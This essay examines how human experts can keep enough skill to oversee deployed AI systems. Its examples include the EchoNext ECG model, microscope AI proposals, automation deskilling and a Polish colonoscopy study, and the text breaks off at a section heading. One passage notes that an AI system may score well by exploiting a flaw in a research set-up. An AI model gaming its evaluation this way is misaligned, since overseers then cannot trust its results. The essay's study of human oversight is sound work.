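# Preserving human understanding of a domain while AI systems operate in it

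## The argument for learning from a system while it stays in use

Experts who work with a capable AI system may gradually lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. One proposed remedy is to study the system and teach those experts what it has learned, while it stays in use. The proposal grew out of AI safety research and applies to any field where a model does skilled work and people are still responsible for the results.

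A cardiology tool called EchoNext is one such model. It reads a standard electrocardiogram (ECG), the cheap and routine recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates whether the patient has structural heart disease, a group of conditions that includes faulty valves and weakened heart muscle. Doctors confirm such disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that many patients never get. Physicians and scientists at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital and Columbia University trained the model on ECGs and echocardiograms from about 230,000 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for use. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a comparison with cardiologists over 3,200 ECG readings; 13 cardiologists took part, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool flags heart disease with 77% accuracy*.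 The model's accuracy was 77%. Cardiologists working alone reached 64%, and cardiologists who could see the model's output reached 69%. (The hospital has an interest here, since it helped fund the company that now develops the tool.)

The developers also ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had never had an echocardiogram. It marked about 9% of them as high risk. Roughly half of that group later had an echocardiogram, and nearly three quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease, about double the usual rate. In a separate trial, the model flagged a 45-year-old man whom an emergency department had treated for asthma and sent home. The follow-up scan showed advanced disease of the heart muscle, and he had a transplant six months later.

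EchoNext is a deployed system, meaning an AI model in regular use whose outputs people act on. Human oversight of a deployed system means that people can notice when an output is wrong and override it, but they can also override correct outputs. A cardiologist who simply copied EchoNext would have scored about 77%. The cardiologists who saw its output scored 69%, so they must have changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Suppose overseers reverse a fraction c of the wrong outputs and a fraction r of the correct ones. If the system is right 77% of the time, they raise its accuracy only if 0.23c is greater than 0.77r, which means reversing wrong outputs at more than three times the rate at which they reverse correct ones. Accuracy is a crude measure, because a missed case of heart failure harms a patient far more than an unneeded scan does. The most important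 comparison is therefore between the share of serious errors that overseers catch and the correct outputs they reverse.

When a cardiologist disagrees with EchoNext's score, an echocardiogram can show which is right, but only if the patient gets one. The scan will reveal a false alarm, but a missed case may go undetected because a low score gives doctors no reason to order a scan. The patient then depends on a doctor who reads the same ECG and distrusts the score. Sometimes that distrust will be justified. EchoNext's developers drew their data from eight affiliated hospitals, and good results there do not guarantee good results elsewhere. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* therefore tests a smaller version of the model on an outside database.

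The doctor needs some idea of what the model responds to to have good reason to distrust a score. Cardiologists have long looked for a few known signs of valve disease in an ECG, such as those of an enlarged left ventricle. A review article, *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, describes deep learning models that also detect patterns "imperceptible to human readers". Nobody wrote those patterns into the software. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such models as grown more than built, because developers set the conditions of training but cannot simply read how the resulting vast array of numbers works.

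Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly and calls this branch mechanistic interpretability. Extraction means turning what a model has learned into a form that people can study, whether they get it from the model's internals, its visible reasoning or its own explanations. The two overlap, but an interpretability result may concern only the model, for instance that one group of its units activates another, whereas extraction from EchoNext succeeds when it yields knowledge about hearts.

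### Microscope AI

The idea that a trained model could teach people about the world is older than today's chatbots. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, compared visualising a neural network to looking through a telescope, which teaches you something about the telescope but much more about the stars. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen gave a small example in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). They used a model trained on more than 50,000 fonts to describe any letter shape with 40 numbers. Subtracting the average of those numbers for some ordinary fonts from the average for some bold fonts gives a direction along which any font gets bolder. As the letter A gets bolder, its crossbar moves down, which keeps the enclosed white space open. Professional type designers also lower the crossbar for legibility, but nobody had programmed that rule into the model.

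Carter and Nielsen wanted people to absorb a model's concepts into their own thinking rather than outsource their thinking to it, but they admitted that this was far off. For example, their tool applied a rule about white space that was only implicit in the model, but it did not state the rule.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a more ambitious version. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) It is AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's own interpretation of the views of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah was uneasy that people worried about AI safety had accepted that someone would build agents, systems that act in the world by themselves, despite the dangers. Microscope AI, a term Nick Cammarata coined, was an alternative to building them. Developers would train a model only to predict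 some body of data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and use the findings to make decisions. Olah liked to use Google Translate as an example. Instead of translations, a microscope would give users access to all the linguistic knowledge the software implicitly holds, so they would no longer need it to translate.

Hubinger returned to the plan a year later in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). As a safeguard, he added that developers should verify during training that the model only predicts and does not optimise, meaning that it does not search for the actions that best serve some goal. He was unsure that anyone could separate the two cleanly, since a model probably has to run some search to answer questions about the best action. The 2019 post had also allowed for some automated use of the findings, but in the 2020 version their purpose is to inform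 human decisions.

### Why it looked uncompetitive

Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before its release. When a system is used only as a microscope, every action depends on a person who has first understood the relevant knowledge. If EchoNext were used this way, it would never score a patient. Researchers would work out which patterns it had learned, cardiologists would learn to see them, and the cardiologists would then have to read all 85,000 ECGs themselves.

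Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Hubinger's post cites on this point, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how human involvement limits the speed of a process. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else, even infinitely, makes the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A person who accounts for half the delay in an automated trading decision limits the speedup to a factor of two, however good the software becomes. Gwern had in mind people who only review and approve a machine's suggestions. Under microscope AI, people must study first and then do the task themselves, so h is larger. Firms and armies that remove the person will outpace those that do not, and their advantage will grow as the AI improves. Gwern adds that the people left in the loop become "deskilled", like drivers who follow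 satellite navigation, and their interventions eventually do more harm than good.

Hubinger's overview calls performance "perhaps the biggest question mark" over microscope AI, and his answer depends on the kind of decision. Where an organisation makes a few weighty choices, as in running a company or directing research, keeping a well-informed person in the loop costs little compared with what is at stake, but where it makes a great many small ones, it cannot afford the staff. He also left open the cost of extracting a model's knowledge, which nobody knew in 2020, although training a powerful predictor already looked feasible. The 2019 post describes two ways round the problem, both unlikely. Machine learning researchers might turn away from agents towards understanding their models, or a leading developer might be far enough ahead to use the slower method for a while.

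In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) apply "microscope AI" to the use of interpretability for discovering knowledge, without the original condition that the model stay out of use. Their examples include a study that taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, and another that found previously unknown features of cell shape that help predict which proteins immune cells produce. They write that most scientists cannot yet do such work because it takes expertise in machine learning, in interpretability and in the field itself. Companies have also taken it up. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes a search for new concepts inside Evo 2, a model of genomes, though Goodfire sells interpretability and so has a commercial reason to be hopeful.

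### A weaker proposal and its five premises

A weaker proposal is to drop the rule that nothing happens until a person has understood. The system keeps working at full speed while researchers extract what it has learned, and the experts who oversee it study the results so that they can keep questioning its outputs. For example, EchoNext would score every ECG as before. Researchers would look for a waveform pattern behind its high scores, use echocardiograms to check that the pattern is associated with disease, and turn it into teaching cases. A cardiologist who had learned the pattern might then spot it in an ECG that the model had scored low, and order an echocardiogram.

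This answers most of the competitiveness objection, because no patient's result has to wait for anyone to learn anything. Some cost remains. Somebody has to pay for the research and for the experts' hours of study, and a rival who skips both saves money. The weaker proposal also gives up much of the protection that microscope AI promised. Most outputs take effect before anyone has understood them, so safety depends on people catching the bad ones. The argument that extraction will help them do so has five premises:

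1. Working beside a capable system erodes expertise.
2. The system holds knowledge that experts lack and that can be extracted.
3. Experts can learn this knowledge and keep it.
4. Experts who have learned it catch more of the system's errors.
5. This remains true as the system improves.

If premise 1 is false, there is no lost skill to restore. If cardiologists read ECGs as well after ten years of working with EchoNext as they did before, the hospital can rely on the skills they already have. Teaching them new patterns might still make them better doctors, but that would be ordinary professional training, which needs no special argument about oversight.

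Premise 2 contains two claims, and either could be false. A system might outperform experts only because it never tires or skips a detail, in which case experts would have nothing new to learn from it. Or it might hold knowledge that nobody can extract in a usable form. Amodei mentions models that predict DNA and protein sequences well using patterns that people often cannot understand and that give them no biological insight, though he adds that interpretability has begun to help. Quantity is another obstacle. Anthropic's researchers identified more than 30 million features, roughly individual concepts, in one mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If extraction yields nothing, or far too much for anyone to sort through, experts must judge new outputs using only what they already knew.

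Premise 3 fails if knowledge can be extracted from the system but experts cannot absorb it, or forget it within months. The knowledge then stays in research papers. A hospital could still build it into a checklist or a second piece of software, but its cardiologists would then rely on that tool to oversee the system and would have to take the tool on trust too.

Premise 4 could fail even if experts learn everything they are taught. Researchers extract the model's mistakes along with the rest of what it has learned, so a cardiologist trained on EchoNext's patterns may come to read ECGs as EchoNext does and agree with it when it is wrong. Training might also make doctors more willing to override the system. Since correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, a small increase in how often doctors override correct outputs can cancel out a large increase in how often they catch errors. The experts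 would then understand their field better without overseeing the system any better.

If premise 5 fails, extraction helps only temporarily, while the capability gap, the distance between the system's performance and that of its overseers, is small. After that, the experts slide into blind dependence, relying on a system without being able to tell when it fails. Olah had found that more capable vision models tended to have clearer concepts inside them. He guessed that this trend would hold until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger thought this decline in interpretability might only reflect the limits of a human reader, and that an overseer with AI assistance could keep up. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of their workings may widen as models grow. In 2025,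 Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He expected interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. These forecasts concern only whether anyone will be able to read the models. Premise 5 also requires that working experts have time to learn what the readers find, and that this knowledge still helps them with errors that become rarer and harder to spot.

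## What it means to stay competent in a field

Words such as "expertise" and "understanding" cover at least four abilities. The case of a patient whose aortic valve has narrowed, so that the heart must push harder to force blood through it, illustrates them. The first is knowing the right answer, which a nurse may have from the scan result without knowing anything else about it. The second is unaided competence, which a cardiologist has if they can read the ECG with the software switched off. The third is domain understanding, which means grasping why the answer is right. Someone with this ability can explain that the extra work thickens the wall of the left ventricle, and that a thicker wall often produces taller waves on the ECG. Domain understanding also helps with cases that nobody has taught. For example, years of high blood pressure also thicken that wall, so tall waves alone do not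 prove valve disease. The fourth is judging someone else's answer. When the answer comes from a deployed system, this means second-guessing, or deciding that a particular output is wrong and overriding it.

Oversight consists of this fourth ability, which *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) treats as the core of expertise. The paper draws on sociology to describe an expert as someone who can assess credibility, relevance and uncertainty, which takes more than having information. The important question for training is whether people can keep this ability after they lose the others.

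### Four hard cases

A junior doctor reads a colleague's diagnosis of a rare disease and agrees with every step, though she would never have thought of it herself. She can catch a mistake in what her colleague wrote, such as a misread blood test. But if another disease fits the symptoms better and her colleague never considered it, she will probably miss it too, because she is working from the facts her colleague selected. She could check even less of EchoNext's output, which is a score with no steps to follow.

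People can check some AI outputs without being able to produce them, just as a music critic who cannot play the violin can hear that a violinist is out of tune. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes hypothetical software that flags possible threats for security staff. If it flags an unarmed man, a guard can look at the video, see no weapon and leave him alone. The guard does not need to know how the software works, because he can check for a weapon himself. A cardiologist usually cannot check a low EchoNext score this way. Without a scan, her main evidence is the ECG, so to judge the score she has to read the ECG herself, which is the task EchoNext performed.

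*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes about AI in science, including designs for quantum optics experiments that at first seemed impossible. It also warns that a system may score well by exploiting a flaw in the research set-up. A sound design and an exploited flaw can both look like a surprisingly good result, and telling them apart takes someone who knows the experiment.

The third case is a pilot who knows aerodynamics but has not flown by hand for years. He may be able to notice and explain the aircraft's odd behavior, but he also has to correct it, perhaps within seconds. Jonathan Zittrain recounts in *Intellectual Debt* how Boeing fitted the 737 Max with more powerful engines that tended to push its nose up, then altered the software to push the nose down. Boeing expected pilots to know what to do if the software acted wrongly, for instance on a false sensor reading. Two of the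 aircraft crashed. There may be time to get a second opinion before overriding a diagnosis, but a pilot who overrides an autopilot has to fly the plane himself right away. Overseeing an autopilot therefore requires the ability to fly unaided, however well the pilot understands the theory.

A calculator user seems to need much less. Suppose she wants 48 × 52 and the display reads 24,960. Rounding both numbers to 50 gives 2,500, so she has probably typed an extra zero. If she gets 2,496 but copies it down as 2,469, she can spot the mistake from the last digit, which should be 6 because 8 × 2 is 16. She can catch both errors even if she has forgotten long multiplication, because these checks are much easier than the calculation. The calculator also almost never gets the arithmetic wrong, so she mainly has to look for her own mistakes.

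Gutoreva and colleagues point out that people have always handed mental work to tools, and that they often specialised as a result instead of declining. They think the danger comes from unstructured delegation, where nobody has decided which parts of the work people should keep. Generative AI makes this more likely because it can also weigh the evidence and recommend a conclusion. Someone who asks a chatbot for an answer, and then asks it whether the answer is plausible, has handed over both the calculation and the rough estimate used to check it.

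A person overseeing an AI system needs to be able to do the job themselves only when there is no easier way to check the system's output, as with an ECG when there is no scan to compare it with, or when overriding the system means taking over from it. In other cases, understanding the domain and having a quick independent test are enough.

### Knowing the field and knowing the model

An engineer might know which hospitals supplied EchoNext's training data and how often it errs in older patients, yet know little about hearts, while a cardiologist might understand hearts but know little about EchoNext. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes LIME, a tool that approximates a complicated model's behaviour around a single case with a simpler model that people can read. If the complicated model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME may show that sneezing and headache counted in favour of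 the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. This result describes the model, and people can use it to judge the prediction only if they know enough medicine to tell whether sneezing is good evidence of flu.

Understanding the model is still useful. The engineer can warn doctors that the training data included few patients of a certain kind, which they could not learn from cardiology. But people easily overrate how well they understand a model. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites work by Chromik and colleagues, who gave people explanations of a model's behaviour that seemed easy to follow. The participants felt they understood the model but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

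Wood and Rebera call a model opaque in practice if the people using it lack the time or training to examine it, and opaque in principle if nobody could understand it. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are both. The claim that these systems are opaque in principle may be too strong, since Anthropic's researchers have found millions of features inside one commercial model, but anyone who has to sort through them still faces opacity in practice. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. Retraining makes knowledge of the model out of date but doesn't affect what a cardiologist knows about heart valves. This is a reason to teach overseers about the field, as long as somebody also keeps track of where the current model fails.

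Wood and Rebera think that users need only minimal knowledge of the system if they have good character, trained intuition and practical judgement. They admit that a person in the loop may be too slow to intervene, or too inclined to accept the machine's suggestion (automation bias). Their argument is philosophical and mostly concerns soldiers. The EchoNext comparison is a reason not to extend it too far, because the cardiologists had trained judgement, yet their answers after seeing the model's output were still less accurate than the output itself.

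### Trusting what one cannot check

Nobody can check most of what they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. He argues that he was rational to believe both, though he had no evidence for either.

Hardwig argues that a person without evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it, if they have good reason to think that someone who does have evidence has carried out the necessary inquiry. This reason is odd because it concerns the other person and adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. It holds even if the believer could never carry out, assess or understand the inquiry. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

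Hardwig goes further and argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A layperson may raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. Reading up on the subject does not help much, since a half-informed opinion is still less reliable than the expert's. The exceptions mostly concern the expert's honesty. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

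Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number was obtained, and no one person could have done the experiment. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. Either way, the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

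Much of this also applies to machines. A hospital has better evidence of EchoNext's accuracy than most patients have of their doctor's. But Hardwig's layperson is protected by experts' ability to check one another, which he mentions only in passing. He says bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers can test an argument on its merits and will expose the culprit. A patient can safely defer to a cardiologist partly because other cardiologists can disagree with her. If all of them come to defer to EchoNext, the patient is trusting people who are themselves laypeople about the ECG. Their trust may still rest on evidence, namely the scans researchers used to test the model, but none of them can tell whether the model is wrong about this patient.

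Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should defer to a system that is more accurate than they are. One answer, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, is that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons altogether. The argument is that if the authority has a better track record than you do, mixing in your own opinion will tend to lower your accuracy. The EchoNext comparison fits this argument well. The cardiologists who saw the model's output were 69% accurate, and they could have matched that by copying the model in a random 38% or so of cases and trusting their own unaided reading in the rest.

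Lange nevertheless rejects full replacement. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their own reasons into account when it has not. A struggling human expert hesitates or contradicts herself, but many AI systems give no such sign of trouble. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict also has nothing left to reason with. He proposes that people defer by default and withhold deference in four situations:

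- The case lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

These conditions require different competences. Recognising a case outside the validated domain requires model understanding, such as knowing that EchoNext's data came from eight affiliated hospitals. A statistician can find repeated errors in the records without being able to read an ECG. The comparably reliable second opinion could come from another machine. The individual doctor's domain understanding matters most for the last condition. If she hears a heart murmur through her stethoscope, she has evidence the ECG doesn't contain, but she has to recognise the murmur and know that it can point to valve disease.

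Lange says that his approach reduces the loss of expertise because it keeps people engaged, but he offers no data showing that doctors will stay engaged. A rule telling doctors to override the system when they have a good reason does not preserve their ability to find one, because they will seldom need to look for one if the system is nearly always right.

A person's reliance on a system is warranted, however much of the work they hand over, when there is good evidence that the system is accurate in cases like the present one and when someone would find out if that changed. Without these conditions it is blind dependence, even if the system happens to be right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner learns to allow for the error without knowing what causes it, because she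 sees when each cycle ends. Doctors can learn about EchoNext's high scores in the same way when a scan follows, but years of experience may teach them little about its low scores, which rarely lead to a scan.

### Is reliability enough?

On one view, people need only warranted reliance, and understanding is optional. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defended a version of this view for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. People are justified in trusting a result if a reliable process produced it, even if they can't see inside that process. A process is judged reliable on the basis of testing, checks that its results are robust, its history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Durán has since extended the idea to machine learning. In medicine, there is also an empirical argument for relying on statistical methods. Alex John London, in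 *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate statistical methods that often outperform them.

But a system can be accurate in a test without being reliable, and Durán gives an example. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of his face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, so a classifier that ignores them has no basis for such a claim, however well it sorts a given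 set of photographs. People need to understand crime to recognise this problem, because the accuracy figure does not reveal it.

Reliability can also vary by place. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. That comparison was possible only because clinicians could reach a diagnosis without Watson. So although Durán's reliabilism doesn't require users to look inside the model, it still requires someone in the field to be an expert.

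A stricter reliabilist could reply that outcomes are a better standard than experts' opinions. A hospital could pick some patients with low EchoNext scores at random, scan them and count the missed cases. This would require someone who can read the scans, but no one who can read an ECG. The reply is a good one where such a test exists and errors are fairly common, but testing becomes expensive when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that the model misses disease in fewer than one low-scoring patient in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 scans with no missed cases. The audit also measures only the error rate, so the hospital could have good reason to rely on the model and still have no one who can tell which patients it is wrong about.

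### Answers without explanations

Zittrain accepts that people should often use answers they cannot explain. Aspirin dates from 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995, and the leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil still listed its mechanism as unknown. He calls the gap that forms when people adopt something because it works and put off finding out why "intellectual debt". The Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) summarises his worry that machine learning provides answers "as succinct and impenetrable as those of a Magic 8-Ball", except that they appear to be consistently right.

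Such debt can be worth taking on, as with aspirin, but Zittrain sees three dangers in letting it accumulate. First, without a theory it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual inputs. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. Second, systems interact. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers were using formulas to price the same ordinary book about flies, one at 99.83% of its rival's price and the other at 127.059%. Each full round raised the price by about 27%, and it reached $1.7 million. Each formula was simple and made sense alone, so understanding only one would not have revealed the problem. Third, he worries most that research will shift from seeking explanations to seeking answers, particularly in companies that are satisfied with whatever works.

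Zittrain sees a theory as a source of early warning, because when events depart from it, people know that something has changed and can look for the reason. A cardiologist who knows why a thickened heart produces tall waves can work out which other conditions might hide them, while a user who knows only that high scores usually mean disease has to wait for errors to show up in the figures. The aspirin example counts against him to some extent, because doctors used the drug for decades without knowing how it worked. But they could see whether a patient's pain went away, and the drug stayed the same, whereas the next version of a model may work differently from the last.

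Zittrain wants a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can work first on those where a failure would do the most harm. Extraction is one way to find the missing explanations. But publishing an explanation in a journal only improves the understanding of the field as a whole. The doctor on duty is no better at spotting a wrong score until she has learned the explanation herself.

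A practitioner may believe she has learned something when she has not. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who trust AI tools may come to think they understand more than they do. They draw on experiments about how people misjudge their own knowledge. Participants who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about it. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

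In research, this can take the form of what Messeri and Crockett call the prediction–explanation fallacy, which is treating a model that predicts well as though it explained what causes the result. They also describe how scientists may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test, and may think a tool is neutral when it reflects the viewpoints of its makers and its training data. They argue that more accurate models will not fix these illusions, because the mistake lies in people's beliefs about their own understanding. The evidence is weaker for experts than for the public, since many of the experiments they cite did not involve specialists working in their own field. They also expect the risk to be lower when people use AI for tasks they could do unaided, such as writing code they could have written given enough time, though this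 exception lasts only while people keep the skill.

Some researchers already take precautions. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training neural networks, was written by AI except for one section by its human authors. Citing Messeri and Crockett, they write that AI help can make a project look more settled than it is. They inspected the theorem statements, experimental logs and novelty claims by hand, told the system to weaken or remove claims that weren't fully supported, and asked other specialists to look for what they had missed.

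If people are poor judges of their own understanding, a hospital cannot find out whether its cardiologists are still competent by asking them. It has to measure how well they read ECGs without AI software and how often they notice wrong outputs when using it. The second measurement is needed because a cardiologist who reads well alone may still defer to an output she should question.

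## How experts lose skill when a system does the work

The first premise of the argument is that experts lose skill when they work beside a capable system. The classic explanation of how this happens comes from Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a human operator watched it. Designers tended to see operators as unreliable and wanted to remove them, but still left them every task the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators generally kept two jobs, checking that the automatic system was working and taking over when it wasn't.

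Experienced operators bring a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with only a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so experts who have spent years monitoring an automated system may handle the plant like beginners. They will also find it hard to interpret the gauges, because a swinging reading could mean that the plant is faulty or that they misjudged their last adjustment. They also take over only after something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

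Bainbridge thought that knowledge fades in much the same way. People recall best what they use often, and an operator's knowledge of a plant grows only by controlling the plant and seeing the result. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long. They also lose track of the plant's current state when a system runs it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such feel and must act on very little information.

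People are bad at watching a system do the work. Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

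Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never loses concentration. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. He can't follow them as fast as the computer makes them, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it would be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

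Her paper is a short argument supported by studies of control rooms, not hospitals. A cardiologist using EchoNext does not have to steady a chemical process within minutes, as a control-room operator might, but she too needs practice and feedback. If she looks at the score first and reads the ECG only when something seems odd, she reads fewer ECGs closely and seldom finds out whether her own reading would have been right.

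### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Most of the people who monitored the first automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Medical educators now have names for both situations. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) define deskilling as a decline through disuse, and never-skilling as a failure to acquire an ability that should have formed. They add mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed ability that looks like real learning. Their example is an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students saw misleading AI-generated explanations. The students' diagnoses were less accurate than those made with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right.

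Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing a doctor's current performance with her earlier record. A junior doctor who never learned to read an ECG has no earlier record of that skill, so researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing her with colleagues who trained without the software. A hospital could therefore test its senior staff every year, find no decline, and still be heading for a shortage of people who can read an ECG unaided.

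*Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report for *Nature* (Lenharo, 2026), cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured their worry, not whether they had lost any skill. Only a handful of studies have tested what people can do after a system has been doing the work for them, and the best-known one comes from Poland.

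### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial, in which the tool was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues used this arrangement to study how doctors performed without the tool once they were used to it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

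The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to give staff time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

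If the tool caused this drop, it matters for patients, because doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers. But the comparison was not randomised, and more than the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried with so many more patients, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it.

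One result is especially consistent with a change in the patients. Even with the tool switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found unaided in the first. Either the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had declined so far that the tool could not make up the difference. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that randomised trials of these tools may have exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison group had also got used to AI and were performing below their normal level. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, replies that this claim about the trials is hard to support without checking how each one was run. She also thinks that some difference between the two groups of patients probably remains after the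 adjustment. She notes that the doctors' overall rate without AI, 25.7%, was well below the 35% that American doctors aim for, so the result may not apply to them.

The decline also varied by centre and was largest at those that had started with the highest rates, such as one that fell 12.1 points from 39.7%. One would expect this if those high rates were partly luck. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). They found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. These findings are too rare to rule out a decline, but there is no sign that doctors began to miss the most serious growths.

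In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different reading, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing or wrong. The steady figure for advanced adenomas is compatible with their view, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else. In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that the loss could be larger for sessile serrated lesions. These are also precancerous, but they look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and the study left them out of its main measure. Three of the study's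 authors agreed that this was possible and described the work as "hypothesis-generating".

These doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time alone can't explain the drop, because the abilities of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months. For the same reason, it is doubtful that a few months of using a tool part of the time destroyed an ability built up over 27 years. Their explanation is that doctors who come to rely on the tool become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the tool was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when the tool is off, even though he would still recognise an adenoma if he looked straight at it.

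### Studies that found no loss

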